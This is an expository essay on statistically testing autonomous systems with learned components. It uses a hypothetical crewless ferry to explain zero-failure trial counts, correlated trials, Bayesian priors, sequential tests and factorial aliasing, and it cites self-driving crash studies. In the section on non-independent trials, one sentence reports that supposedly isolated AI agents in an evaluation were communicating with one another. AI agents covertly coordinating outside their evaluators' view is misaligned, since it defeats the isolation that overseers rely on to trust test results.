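# Statistical Assurance of Autonomous Systems with Interacting Learned Components

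## What a test of an autonomous system has to show

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions while carrying out a task people have given it. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones and crewless ships. Many of these systems contain learned components, which are parts whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. The output of one learned component is often the input of another. Before such a system is used around people, its owner or a regulator will want assurance, which here means confidence, justified by evidence, that the system will perform acceptably in its intended use.

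Tests supply much of that evidence, but a test covers only the conditions in which it took place, and the machine will spend most of its working life in others. Testers therefore use statistics to reason from the conditions they tried to those they did not. The usual methods rely on assumptions that are safe for a pump or an aircraft wing but often fail for a machine with several learned components.

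Research on testing autonomous systems developed around the American military. The Pentagon held a workshop on the subject in 2015, and in 2018 the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, published two papers on it. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) examines how testers could judge a machine's decisions as well as its results, and *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) reviews the state of the field. IDA later published *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a roadmap for working testers. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) matches thirteen difficulties with methods that may ease them. Most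 of the reasoning about tests in these military documents applies equally to civilian machines.

### A ferry without a crew

A hypothetical ferry carries passengers across a busy harbour with nobody at the helm. It makes 40 crossings a day among yachts, tugs, kayaks and the occasional container ship. All numbers given for it are invented.

Three learned components steer the ferry. The detector takes camera images and radar returns and lists the objects on the water, with a type, position and speed for each. The predictor uses the most recent lists to work out the few paths each moving vessel is most likely to follow over the next 60 seconds, with a probability for each path. The planner combines those paths with the ferry's position and destination to set a heading and speed. This cycle repeats every second. The planner never receives an image, so it depends entirely on the output of the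 other two components. If the detector labels a kayak as foam, the predictor won't predict the kayak's path and the planner won't steer to avoid it.

A near miss occurs when another vessel or a person in the water is less than 30 metres from the hull during a crossing, outside the berths. The 30-metre limit is arbitrary, but the operator has to set it before testing begins, or people will argue over each close pass afterwards. The operator wants to claim that, over a year of ordinary service in whatever weather and traffic the harbour authority permits, no more than one crossing in 1,000 will include a near miss. At 40 crossings a day, that allows about one such crossing every 25 days.

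### Factors, responses and effects

According to Porter and colleagues, the basic steps of test design are the same for autonomous systems as for other systems. Testers still identify what the system is for, choose outcomes to measure, list the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and pick the combinations of conditions to try. A trial is one run of the system under recorded conditions, such as one crossing by the ferry. A factor is a condition that the tester varies or records, such as visibility or traffic. The response is the outcome that the tester measures, which for the ferry is whether a near miss occurred.

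Suppose we knew the ferry's true rate of near misses in four sets of conditions, and how often each set occurred in two different years. The figures below are invented.

| Conditions | Near misses per 10,000 crossings | Share of crossings, ordinary year | Share of crossings, foggy year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, light traffic | 5 | 70% | 66% |
| Clear, heavy traffic | 15 | 25% | 25% |
| Fog, light traffic | 10 | 4% | 4% |
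| Fog, heavy traffic | 60 | 1% | 5% |

A main effect is the average change in the response when one factor changes. With equal weight on light and heavy traffic, the rate is 10 in clear weather and 35 in fog, so the main effect of visibility is 25 near misses per 10,000 crossings. But fog adds only 5 near misses when traffic is light and 45 when it is heavy, so the average describes neither kind of traffic well. When the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another, statisticians call this an interaction effect. Its size here is 45 minus 5, or 40, although many textbooks report half that difference. The mechanism may be that fog makes the detector pick up boats late, which does little harm until the harbour is so full that the planner has no room left to turn.

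The last two columns show the operational distribution, which is how often each condition occurs in real use. Weighting each rate by its share of crossings gives 8.25 near misses per 10,000 crossings in the ordinary year, so the operator's claim, which allows 10, is true. The same calculation gives 10.45 in the foggy year, so the claim is false even though the ferry has not changed.

Sparrow and colleagues warn that the relevant distributions for autonomous systems are likely to be unknown, even when no enemy is trying to upset them, and conclude that statistical sampling of situations will not solve the testing problem. This is partly too pessimistic for the ferry, since harbours keep records of fog and ship movements, but nobody has records of how often a kayaker will dart across the bow to see whether the ferry stops.

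An average also hides the worst row of the table. Porter and colleagues say a test should establish where the system performs well and where it performs badly, not just whether it is adequate. Developers need to know this to find faults, and users need to know it to decide when to leave the system switched off. An operator who knew about the figure of 60 could keep the ferry in its berth on foggy days with heavy traffic.

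### Why every result rests on a model

In the ordinary year, one crossing in a hundred takes place in both fog and heavy traffic, so a short programme of trials could easily include none. The tester could instead estimate the rate for these crossings by assuming that the effects of fog and heavy traffic add up. The rate is 5 in light traffic and clear weather, fog adds 5 and heavy traffic adds 10, which gives an estimate of 20. The true rate is 60. The tester got the estimate from an assumption about how conditions affect behaviour, which is a model, and not from trials of that combination.

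A tester can avoid such assumptions only by testing every combination of conditions, and the Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system may meet billions or trillions of them. Testing them all is infeasible, so the tester has to test some and generalise to the rest. Porter and colleagues write, "Valid generalization is not possible without a model." The model may be an equation, a simulation or only an engineer's expectation, and it need not be true in every detail so long as its predictions are good enough to use. The less the tester understands about what drives the system's behaviour, the closer an untested condition must be to a tested one for the generalisation to be safe, and the more trials are needed to reach the same confidence.

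A good model can greatly reduce the amount of testing a system needs, as it does for aircraft. Aerodynamics lets engineers predict the edges of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres within which an aircraft can fly safely. Test pilots fly near those edges, and the engineers infer that the aircraft is safe inside them and will fail beyond them. Their measurements may be imprecise, but they know that airspeed affects lift. The same theory also applies to the next aircraft.

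Learned decisions have no such common theory. Porter and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical car that learns to find the edge of the road. In many places the ground rises at the roadside, because of a kerb, a pavement or a bank, and the car may come to rely on that rise. In trials on such roads, it will appear to detect the edge perfectly. Then it comes to a cliff, finds no rise, and drives off. The car processed the cliff just as it processed every other road, but the testers were wrong about what it was using to find the edge. More trials on kerbed roads would only have strengthened their mistaken belief. The ferry's detector could have a similar fault. If nearly every boat in its training images was under way, it might recognise boats largely by their wakes and miss a drifting boat, which leaves no wake.

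They advise testers to look for behaviour that the testers failed to predict, whether it turned out well or badly. Although passengers care about near misses, surprises matter because the operator is making a claim about future crossings. If a ferry does unexpectedly well in fog, the tester's model of it is wrong and may overestimate the ferry in other conditions. Researchers at IDA disagree about how far formal experimental designs remain useful when the tester's model is in doubt.

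### Perceive, reason and select

To say which conditions matter, a tester needs an account of how the machine gets from its sensors to an action. Sparrow and colleagues divide the process into perceiving, reasoning and selecting. Perception turns raw signals into identified objects, such as a dog 12 metres away on a certain bearing. Reasoning works out what those objects imply, including what they will do next. Selection picks a course of action. They use "select" rather than "decide" because the machine has already made decisions by then, for example about whether a signal indicates any object at all. They add that the divisions are not always clean. On the ferry, the detector handles perception, the predictor handles most of the reasoning and the planner handles selection, but a tester could reasonably count some of the predictor's work as perception.

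Other authors divide the process differently. The Department of Defense uses the observe-orient-decide-act loop, the American colonel John Boyd's description of decision-making. Its worked example is an undersea vehicle, which observes and acts through contact with the water but orients and decides wholly in software. The loop is useful because it includes the sensors and the machinery, where a delay or a badly calibrated instrument can upset every later step. Porter and colleagues sort decisions into three kinds: setting goals, defining the current situation and choosing the next action. People set the ferry's main goal of reaching the other side, so a test of the ferry would concentrate on the second and third kinds.

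A fatal accident in 2018 shows why the steps matter. A self-driving Uber test car struck a pedestrian who was crossing a road at night, and early reports suggested that the car had detected the person but taken no evasive action. Sparrow and colleagues, writing before the official investigation had finished, suggested several possible explanations. The car might have mistaken the pedestrian for something harmless like a plastic bag, or misjudged where the pedestrian was, both of which would be failures of perception. It might have reasoned that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. Or it might have identified the hazard correctly and left the response to the human safety driver, because its designers knew how often such alarms were false. A tester would record a collision in every case, but each explanation requires a different repair and implies a different set of other situations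 in which the car would be dangerous. IDA therefore calls for recordings from inside the machine.

In a conventional vehicle, a person takes part in all of these steps. The Department of Defense describes the human operator as observing the conditions and adjusting the system to them. Tests of an ordinary ferry could therefore concentrate on the hull, the engines and the steering. The test plan did not need a factor for children's sailing races, because a captain who met one would see the small sails, expect erratic turns, and slow down or wait. The captain's training and common sense covered harbour conditions that the test plan left out. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that without a human operator, tests will need to provide explicit assurance against the failures that people used to prevent.

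Putting a person back on board just to watch does not restore the old arrangement. The same paper discusses two crashes in which Tesla cars using Autopilot, a semi-autonomous system, hit stationary fire trucks. The design relied on drivers to notice such obstacles, but the drivers were distracted. People are poor at staying alert for long periods when they have nothing to do.

### Systems that pose no new problem

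Some autonomous machines need no new test methods. An anti-lock braking system compares a reading from an easily understood sensor with a threshold to determine whether to pump the brakes. Its perception, reasoning and selection are all trivial, and a tester can work through the range of readings. Sparrow and colleagues put smart cruise control and hands-free parking in the same class. They contrast these with systems at the other extreme, which take in many kinds of input, build and maintain a world model, work out possible courses of action and choose among them. A world model is the machine's stored description of its surroundings and its own state. No sharp line separates the two classes. As manufacturers add sensors to a car and let its software control more of the driving, the number of possible situations grows until testing them all is no longer feasible.

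Porter and colleagues reach a similar division by different reasoning. Under their definition, even a pressure-operated landmine is autonomous, since it triggers without an operator. Testing one requires no revolutionary method, because everyone knows that pressure sets it off, whether from a soldier or a passer-by. A sentinel robot that shoots at approaching enemies has much the same task, but a tester who does not know which features it uses to identify an enemy, or how it estimates distance, can say little about what it will do in a new place.

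Sparrow and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the number of possible situations, while Porter and colleagues attribute it to how well people understand the machine. The two problems usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A small learned component with two inputs may be impossible to interpret but easy to test in full. People can inspect a program of many thousand handwritten rules, but they may be unable to check that the rules cover every case.

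The ferry is difficult on both counts. Its list of objects and predicted paths is a world model, and Sparrow and colleagues distinguish incorrect world models from incomplete ones. An incorrect model conflicts with the facts, as when the list shows foam where there is a kayak. An incomplete model may be accurate in every entry but lack something that a good decision requires. Their example is a car that measures the grip of its wheels but stores nothing about temperature or recent weather, and so brakes worse on ice than it could. The ferry's list gives the type, position and speed of each vessel but not whether anyone is keeping a lookout. If a yacht's skipper had gone below, the list would show the yacht correctly, but the predictor might still predict that it would give way. A tester who compared the detector's list with the true positions of the boats would find no error.

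## How many trials a reliability claim needs

The ferry's operator claims that no more than one crossing in 1,000 will include a near miss. Suppose the ferry makes a series of trial crossings without a near miss. We can then calculate the fewest crossings that would support the claim.

### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the probability that a crossing includes a near miss. Assume that p is the same for every crossing and that the outcome of one crossing has no bearing on the next. The probability of a clean crossing is then 1 − p, and the probability of n clean crossings in a row is (1 − p)^n. A ferry with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 90% chance of completing 100 clean crossings, so 100 clean crossings are poor evidence that the rate is any lower. It has only a 5% chance of completing 2,995. Testers often treat 5% as low enough, and say that they have 95% confidence in the claim. To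 find the number of crossings for any other rate, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Claimed rate of near misses | Clean crossings needed | Time at 40 crossings a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 8 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 75 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 205 years |

For a small failure rate p, the number of crossings needed is close to 3 divided by p, so supporting a claim of a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many crossings.

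The 95% means that a ferry that breaks the limit will pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that a ferry that has passed is 95% likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on what people knew about the ferry beforehand.

The rule gives a minimum test length, and many ferries that meet the claim would fail a test that short. At its ordinary-year rate of 8.25 near misses per 10,000 crossings, the ferry meets the claim but has only an 8% chance of completing 2,995 crossings without a near miss. Even a ferry with a rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the claimed limit, has a 26% chance of at least one near miss in that many crossings. To allow for bad luck, a tester can plan a longer test, with about 4,740 crossings if one near miss is acceptable or 6,300 if two are.

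The tester must choose between these plans before the first crossing. Suppose the operator restarts the count after every near miss and stops after 2,995 consecutive clean crossings. A ferry with a near-miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 will eventually pass this test, after about 19,000 crossings on average. The final clean run looks the same as one from a test with no restarts, so testers need to report every crossing.

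### Failure rates too low to test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft computers that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. A laboratory testing 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for a single failure.

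Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system rarely receives inputs. The two authors calculated that, at a tenth of a second per test, a system with one new input a day would need 1.32 years of testing to reach the same standard. With one input a second, the rate at which the ferry's software repeats its cycle, it would need about 114,000 years.

Reliability growth models use the history of past repairs to predict how reliable a program has become. In one experiment, the failure probability of a program fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

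Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why more testing brings diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so testers remove them first and are left with bugs that rarely cause failures. In data from one military control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the software for a long time afterwards. Deciding how much the crossings before a software update still count is therefore a separate problem.

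The same paper gives a formula for someone who begins with no opinion about a program's reliability. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of another t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t), so the program has an even chance of running for as long again without failing. If we count crossings instead of hours, a ferry with 2,995 clean crossings has only a 17% chance of getting through the next year's 14,600 without a near miss. This is consistent with the operator's claim, which allows about 15 near misses a year, but it shows that a clean trial is weak evidence about a much longer period.

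Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the problem was a lack of evidence, which better mathematics could not solve. One way around it is to design the surrounding system so that it does not depend on extremely reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, designers could not assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

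### Miles on the road

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used the same arithmetic to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. At that rate, the zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

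Since even good cars will have some fatal crashes, the report also calculated how far cars must be driven to measure the fatal crash rate or to show an improvement.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
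| Show a 20% improvement on the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement if it exists. Small improvements take many more miles to show than large ones. It would take 215 billion miles to show that the cars cause 5% fewer deaths than human drivers. For injuries, the report's formula gives only about 16 million miles if the cars halve the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that the cars were safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

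Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven far enough to check part of this. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million driverless miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. An earlier study by the same group covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Both distances are well short of the 161 million miles in the table, but that figure is for a 20% improvement, and the measured improvements were several times larger.

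A record of 56.7 million miles is too short to show that a fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. At the human rate in the RAND report, that distance would bring 0.6 deaths on average, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a better than even chance of recording none. Waymo's total had reached 271 million miles by September 2026, according to a headline linked from Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That is almost the distance in the first row of the table, but it would meet the zero-failure rule only if no crash involving the cars had killed anyone. The RAND rate is national and includes motorways and country roads, so it is also a poor benchmark for taxis in cities.

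Waymo's figures for serious injuries are more informative. The company reports 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than its human benchmark, a reduction of 95%. This implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference too large to be explained by chance. To draw a conclusion about deaths from these figures, a tester still needs to model how often serious crashes are fatal and whether that proportion is the same for Waymo's cars as for others.

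Waymo measured its own performance, so a separate check matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compared federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Its study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, reports a 68% lower crash rate for Waymo, with 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That rate depends on which crashes the researchers counted, because self-driving companies must report minor bumps that ordinary drivers never mention. The researchers judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles were serious enough for a person to have told the police.

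Human driving also changes over time, and Kalra and Paddock warned that this means the benchmark changes too. To account for this, a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles also compared Waymo with newer cars that have modern driver-assistance features. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study found that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than drivers in general and 86% fewer than drivers of the newer cars. The choice of benchmark therefore made little difference in this case.

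### When trials are not independent

The calculations so far treat every trial as independent. But crossings on the same day share conditions such as fog, a sailing race or dried salt on the camera lenses. If the ferry completes its morning crossings without failure, it will probably do the same in the afternoon, so the afternoon's crossings add less evidence than the same number of independent trials would.

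Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation between trials in the same group. If r is 0, crossings on the same day are no more alike than crossings on different days, and if r is 1, all crossings on a given day have the same outcome. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would provide as much information.

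Suppose the operator makes 3,000 clean trial crossings at 30 a day, with a within-day correlation of 0.1 (both figures are invented). The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9, so the 3,000 crossings provide as much evidence as about 770 independent ones. Under the zero-failure rule, that supports a claim of about 1 in 257, far short of the original 1 in 1,000. To support the original claim, the operator would need about 11,700 clean crossings, which would take 390 days instead of 100.

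For a rare event, a correlation of 0.1 is strong. If one crossing includes a near miss, every other crossing that day has about a 10% chance of including one too, compared with the usual 0.1%. Near misses then tend to come several to a day, and most days have none. A ferry with an unacceptable rate can easily go 100 days without a near miss.

Extra crossings on the same day soon add little information. With a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of crossings in one day would give no more information than 10 independent ones. The operator would learn more by spreading the trials over more days and seasons.

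Estimating r is harder. A run with no near misses gives no information about how they cluster. The tester could estimate r from a more common event, such as passes within 60 metres, and assume that near misses cluster in the same way. The design effect is also only a rough guide here, because statisticians derived it for the precision of an estimated average, not for runs without failures.

Testers can also be wrong about which trials are separate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an evaluation had been communicating with one another.

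### Drawing trials from real service

The zero-failure rule supports a claim about the mixture of conditions in which the trials took place. In a 2016 mailing-list post, Peter Bishop, a software reliability specialist, made the usual calculation from the RAND report and found that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that this holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as those the human drivers faced.

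Sparrow and colleagues object to random sampling because of this requirement. They argue that nobody knows the mixture for an autonomous system, in which they include the machine's internal state and training data as well as its surroundings and mission. If the machine keeps learning in service, it is hard even to predict which states it could reach.

A tester can draw a random sample without being able to describe the population, so the objection is too broad. A pollster with a list of voters can choose 1,000 at random without knowing anything about their opinions. Once the ferry is in service, every crossing comes from the operational distribution. If the operator records every crossing, or a random sample of them, kayakers and drifting yachts will appear in about the right proportions even if no one thought to list them.

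This works only once the ferry is in service and carrying passengers. Before then, the operator could use records from the harbour's existing crewed ferry to choose trial times with the right mixture of weather and traffic, but those records cannot show how people will behave around a ferry without a crew.

A sample from service also contains few examples of rare conditions. In the ordinary year, 1% of crossings took place in both fog and heavy traffic, so 2,995 crossings would include about 30 of them. Thirty clean crossings rule out only rates above about 1 in 10 for those conditions, and the true rate was 60 in 10,000. The operator could pass the test with almost no evidence about the most dangerous conditions. To get that evidence, the operator would need to run deliberate trials in fog or simulate rare events.

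A system's record in one place may also mislead about its reliability in another. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to measure the differences between sites well enough to predict the difference in reliability. The crash rate of Waymo's cars also varies by location. It was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco but 4% higher in Austin, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The Austin sample was small, so that result may be due to chance.

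Driving conditions also differ within a city. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The cars did not use motorways during the study. Records from a service therefore answer the objection for that service as long as it does not change, but they are much less useful to an operator who wants to open a new route.

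### Starting from earlier evidence

Sparrow and colleagues recommend combining all the available evidence into one argument, as the armed forces do for explosives. Explosives analysts have to show that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million or one in ten million, which no one could establish by testing alone. Bayesian statistics is a formal way to combine evidence. The tester starts with a prior, which states how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the trials, and then adjusts those probabilities using the trial results.

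The weak point is the prior, since a tester can get almost any answer by choosing an optimistic one. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, considered an expert who is not certain of a claim about a system. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that the ferry's near-miss rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000 crossings, and has no view about the rate if that claim is wrong. In the worst case, a wrong claim would mean a near miss on every crossing. The chance of a near miss on the next crossing could then be as high as 1.01%, with nearly all of that coming from the engineer's 1% doubt.

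Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues extended this reasoning to include trial results, in a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The tester states only the part of the prior that evidence can support, and the calculation fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible. Let θ be the prior confidence that the ferry's rate is no worse than some very good rate ε. The operator wants to show that the rate is no worse than a less demanding limit L. The worst case puts the whole of θ at exactly ε, and the remaining 1 − θ just above L, where the ferry is unacceptable but most likely to complete a clean run. After n clean crossings, the confidence that the ferry meets the limit is at least:

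θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n]

For the ferry, let ε be 1 in 10,000 and L be 1 in 1,000.

| Prior confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000 or better | Clean crossings needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

An operator with strong earlier evidence could save more than two-thirds of the crossings, but with a prior of 50%, the method needs more crossings than the zero-failure rule. The two results are not quite comparable, because only the Bayesian figure is a probability that the ferry meets the limit.

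The saving depends entirely on where the 90% came from. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a builder's last n products all succeeded, someone with no other information should give the next one a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successful ferries would therefore justify 90% for the ninth. But all eight would need records good enough to show a rate of 1 in 10,000, and the ninth would have to be the same kind of product. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could measure such similarity for software. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues instead try to build the prior from tests of the learned components. They combine data on how often different inputs occur in real use with measurements of how easily small changes to an input cause a wrong classification. This gives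 the prior a firmer basis, though the operator must then show how errors in a component lead to near misses.

A single near miss can also reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the most pessimistic choice would then place all of θ at a rate of zero, which the near miss has disproved. To avoid this, the tester has to assume a lowest plausible rate for the ferry and justify that assumption too.

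### Stopping early

A tester can also save trials by checking results as they arrive with a sequential test, which allows repeated checks by fixing the stopping rules in advance. Doing this with an ordinary test is a mistake for the same reason that restarting the count is. The best-known sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, compares two possible failure rates.

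Suppose the operator wants to accept a ferry with a near-miss rate of 1 in 10,000 crossings and reject one with a rate of 1 in 1,000, with about a 5% chance of error in each case. The tester keeps a running score, which is the probability of the results so far under the good rate divided by their probability under the bad rate. The score starts at 1. Each clean crossing raises it by about 0.09%, and each near miss divides it by 10. The ferry passes if the score reaches 19 and fails if it drops to 1/19.

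With no near misses, the ferry passes after 3,270 crossings. With one, it passes after 5,828. It fails if it has two near misses within the first 1,846 crossings. On average, a good ferry needs about 4,200 crossings to reach a result and a bad one about 2,500. A fixed-length test with similar chances of error takes about 6,300 crossings, so the sequential test needs about a third fewer for a good ferry and fewer still for a bad one. The same approach can compare two versions of a machine, such as an old and a new planner, and the test will end quickly if they differ greatly.

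The saving is an average, and an unlucky test can run longer than the fixed one. The method also assumes independent crossings and a constant rate. These assumptions matter more than in the fixed test, because the test can end after a few weeks of unusually calm weather. Requiring the test to cover every season would protect against that but give up much of the saving.

A ferry with a true rate of 8.25 per 10,000 meets the operator's claim, but this test would reject it about nine times in ten. Setting the good rate closer to the limit would make the test accept such a ferry more often, but it would also require many more crossings.

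## Factorial designs and the assumptions learned systems break

So far the ferry has made its trial crossings in whatever conditions occurred in the harbour, which left rare conditions almost untested. A tester can instead choose the conditions. Design of experiments is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing combinations of factor settings so that a tester can estimate the factors' effects from few trials. Its basic tool is the factorial design, which works well for most machinery but relies on assumptions that learned components can break.

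### Coded levels and contrasts

The simplest factorial design gives each factor two settings, called levels, coded −1 and +1. A full factorial design includes every combination of levels. Each combination is a run, which may contain many trials, so two factors need four runs. The table applies this design to the ferry, using invented near-miss rates for different weather and traffic.

| Run | Visibility | Traffic | Visibility × traffic | Near misses per 10,000 crossings |
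|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, light traffic | −1 | −1 | +1 | 5 |
| Clear, heavy traffic | −1 | +1 | −1 | 15 |
| Fog, light traffic | +1 | −1 | −1 | 10 |
| Fog, heavy traffic | +1 | +1 | +1 | 60 |

To estimate the effect of visibility, the tester multiplies each result by the code in the visibility column, adds up the products and divides by half the number of runs. This calculation is a contrast. It gives the average result at +1 minus the average at −1:

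(−5 − 15 + 10 + 60) / 2 = 25

The same calculation gives 30 for traffic. For the interaction effect, the tester multiplies the two codes in each row to get the third column. The contrast is then 20, which is half the earlier figure of 40 by textbook convention.

Every run contributes to every estimate, which makes the design efficient. With three factors and eight runs, each main effect compares the average of four runs with the average of the other four. A tester who started from a baseline and changed one factor at a time would need 16 runs for the same precision and would learn nothing about interaction effects.

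The rates in the table are exact, but a real tester would have to estimate them. At 5 near misses per 10,000 crossings, 2,000 crossings would produce one near miss on average. The tester would do better to measure something that varies on every crossing, such as the distance to the closest vessel, but the operator would then have to show how that distance relates to near misses.

The number of runs doubles with each extra factor, from 32 for five factors to 4,096 for twelve. DOT&E's *Common Test Designs*, a guide from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, suggests full factorials for about three to five factors. With more factors, testers usually make only a carefully chosen subset of the runs, called a fractional factorial design.

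### Aliasing

Suppose a tester wants to study three factors on an early prototype of the ferry, which has far more near misses than the finished one. The factors are camera lens type (A), detector version (B) and traffic (C). A full factorial would take eight runs, but the tester can do only four. The usual method is to list the four combinations of lens and detector and set the traffic for each by multiplying their codes, so that C = AB. The figures are invented and are again exact rates.

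| Run | Lens (A) | Detector (B) | Traffic (C = AB) | Near misses per 100 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old (−1) | Old (−1) | Heavy (+1) | 5 |
| 2 | New (+1) | Old (−1) | Light (−1) | 15 |
| 3 | Old (−1) | New (+1) | Light (−1) | 15 |
| 4 | New (+1) | New (+1) | Heavy (+1) | 5 |

The contrasts for lens and detector are both 0. The contrast for traffic is (5 − 15 − 15 + 5) / 2, or −10. The tester would report that the lens and the detector make no difference and that heavy traffic lowers near misses by 10 per 100 crossings. An operator who believed this might move crossings to the busiest hours.

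In fact, traffic has no effect. Engineers trained each version of the detector on images from the lens of its own generation, so the ferry does well when lens and detector match and badly when they don't. The column for this interaction effect is AB, which the tester also used to set the traffic. The two effects are therefore aliases, and the figure of −10 is their sum. Repeating the four runs would make the estimate of that sum more precise, but no analysis of the results could divide it between the two effects.

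To expose the error, the tester needs the four combinations that the design left out.

| Run | Lens | Detector | Traffic | Near misses per 100 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Old | Old | Light | 5 |
| 6 | New | Old | Heavy | 15 |
| 7 | Old | New | Heavy | 15 |
| 8 | New | New | Light | 5 |

On their own, these runs suggest that heavy traffic raises near misses by 10. Over all eight runs, the two errors cancel and the traffic effect is 0, while the interaction effect between lens and detector is −10. The full set tests every lens with every detector in both kinds of traffic, so the interaction can't be mistaken for an effect of traffic.

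Run 5 alone would probably have been enough to reveal the problem. In light traffic, the old lens and old detector should have about 15 near misses per 100 crossings if traffic explained the results, and about 5 if matching did. A tester who made 100 independent crossings and blamed traffic if 10 or more included a near miss would be wrong about 3% of the time if matching were the cause and 6% if traffic were. However, one run could not separate the two effects if both contributed.

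Testers accept aliasing because of a rule of thumb called sparsity of effects. According to DOT&E, most systems are dominated by some of the main effects and by low-order interaction effects, meaning those that involve few factors. If so, a good design aliases each important effect with one that is probably negligible. With five factors, for example, 16 runs are enough to ensure that main effects and two-factor interaction effects are aliased only with interaction effects of three or more factors. The four-run ferry design does not separate main effects and two-factor interaction effects in this way.

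### A search-and-rescue vessel

Fractional designs can work well on an autonomous vessel. Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, used them to find out when a crewless search-and-rescue vessel would fail to detect a boat in distress. They worked with the Norwegian company Kongsberg and ran every test in its simulator, which Kongsberg had calibrated against sea trials.

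The company's experts listed twelve factors. Six described the situation: wind, waves, visibility, and the boat's heading, speed and distance from the position in its distress call. The other six included the camera's resolution and angle and the boat's size. The response variable was whether the vessel detected the boat.

A full factorial design for the twelve factors would have taken 4,096 runs, and the team began with 16. The vessel detected the boat in 75% of runs when the boat was at the reported position and in none when it was 5 kilometres away. The team already knew that 5 kilometres was too far and had included it to check the method. Six of the factors showed an effect.

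The main effects accounted for 93% of the variation in the results, which the team took as a sign that the estimates were trustworthy. This is weak evidence, because twelve effects fitted to 16 runs of pure noise would account for 80% of the variation on average. With so few runs, the main effects are also aliased with some of the 66 possible two-factor interactions, so a factor that seems to have no effect may have one that an interaction cancels out.

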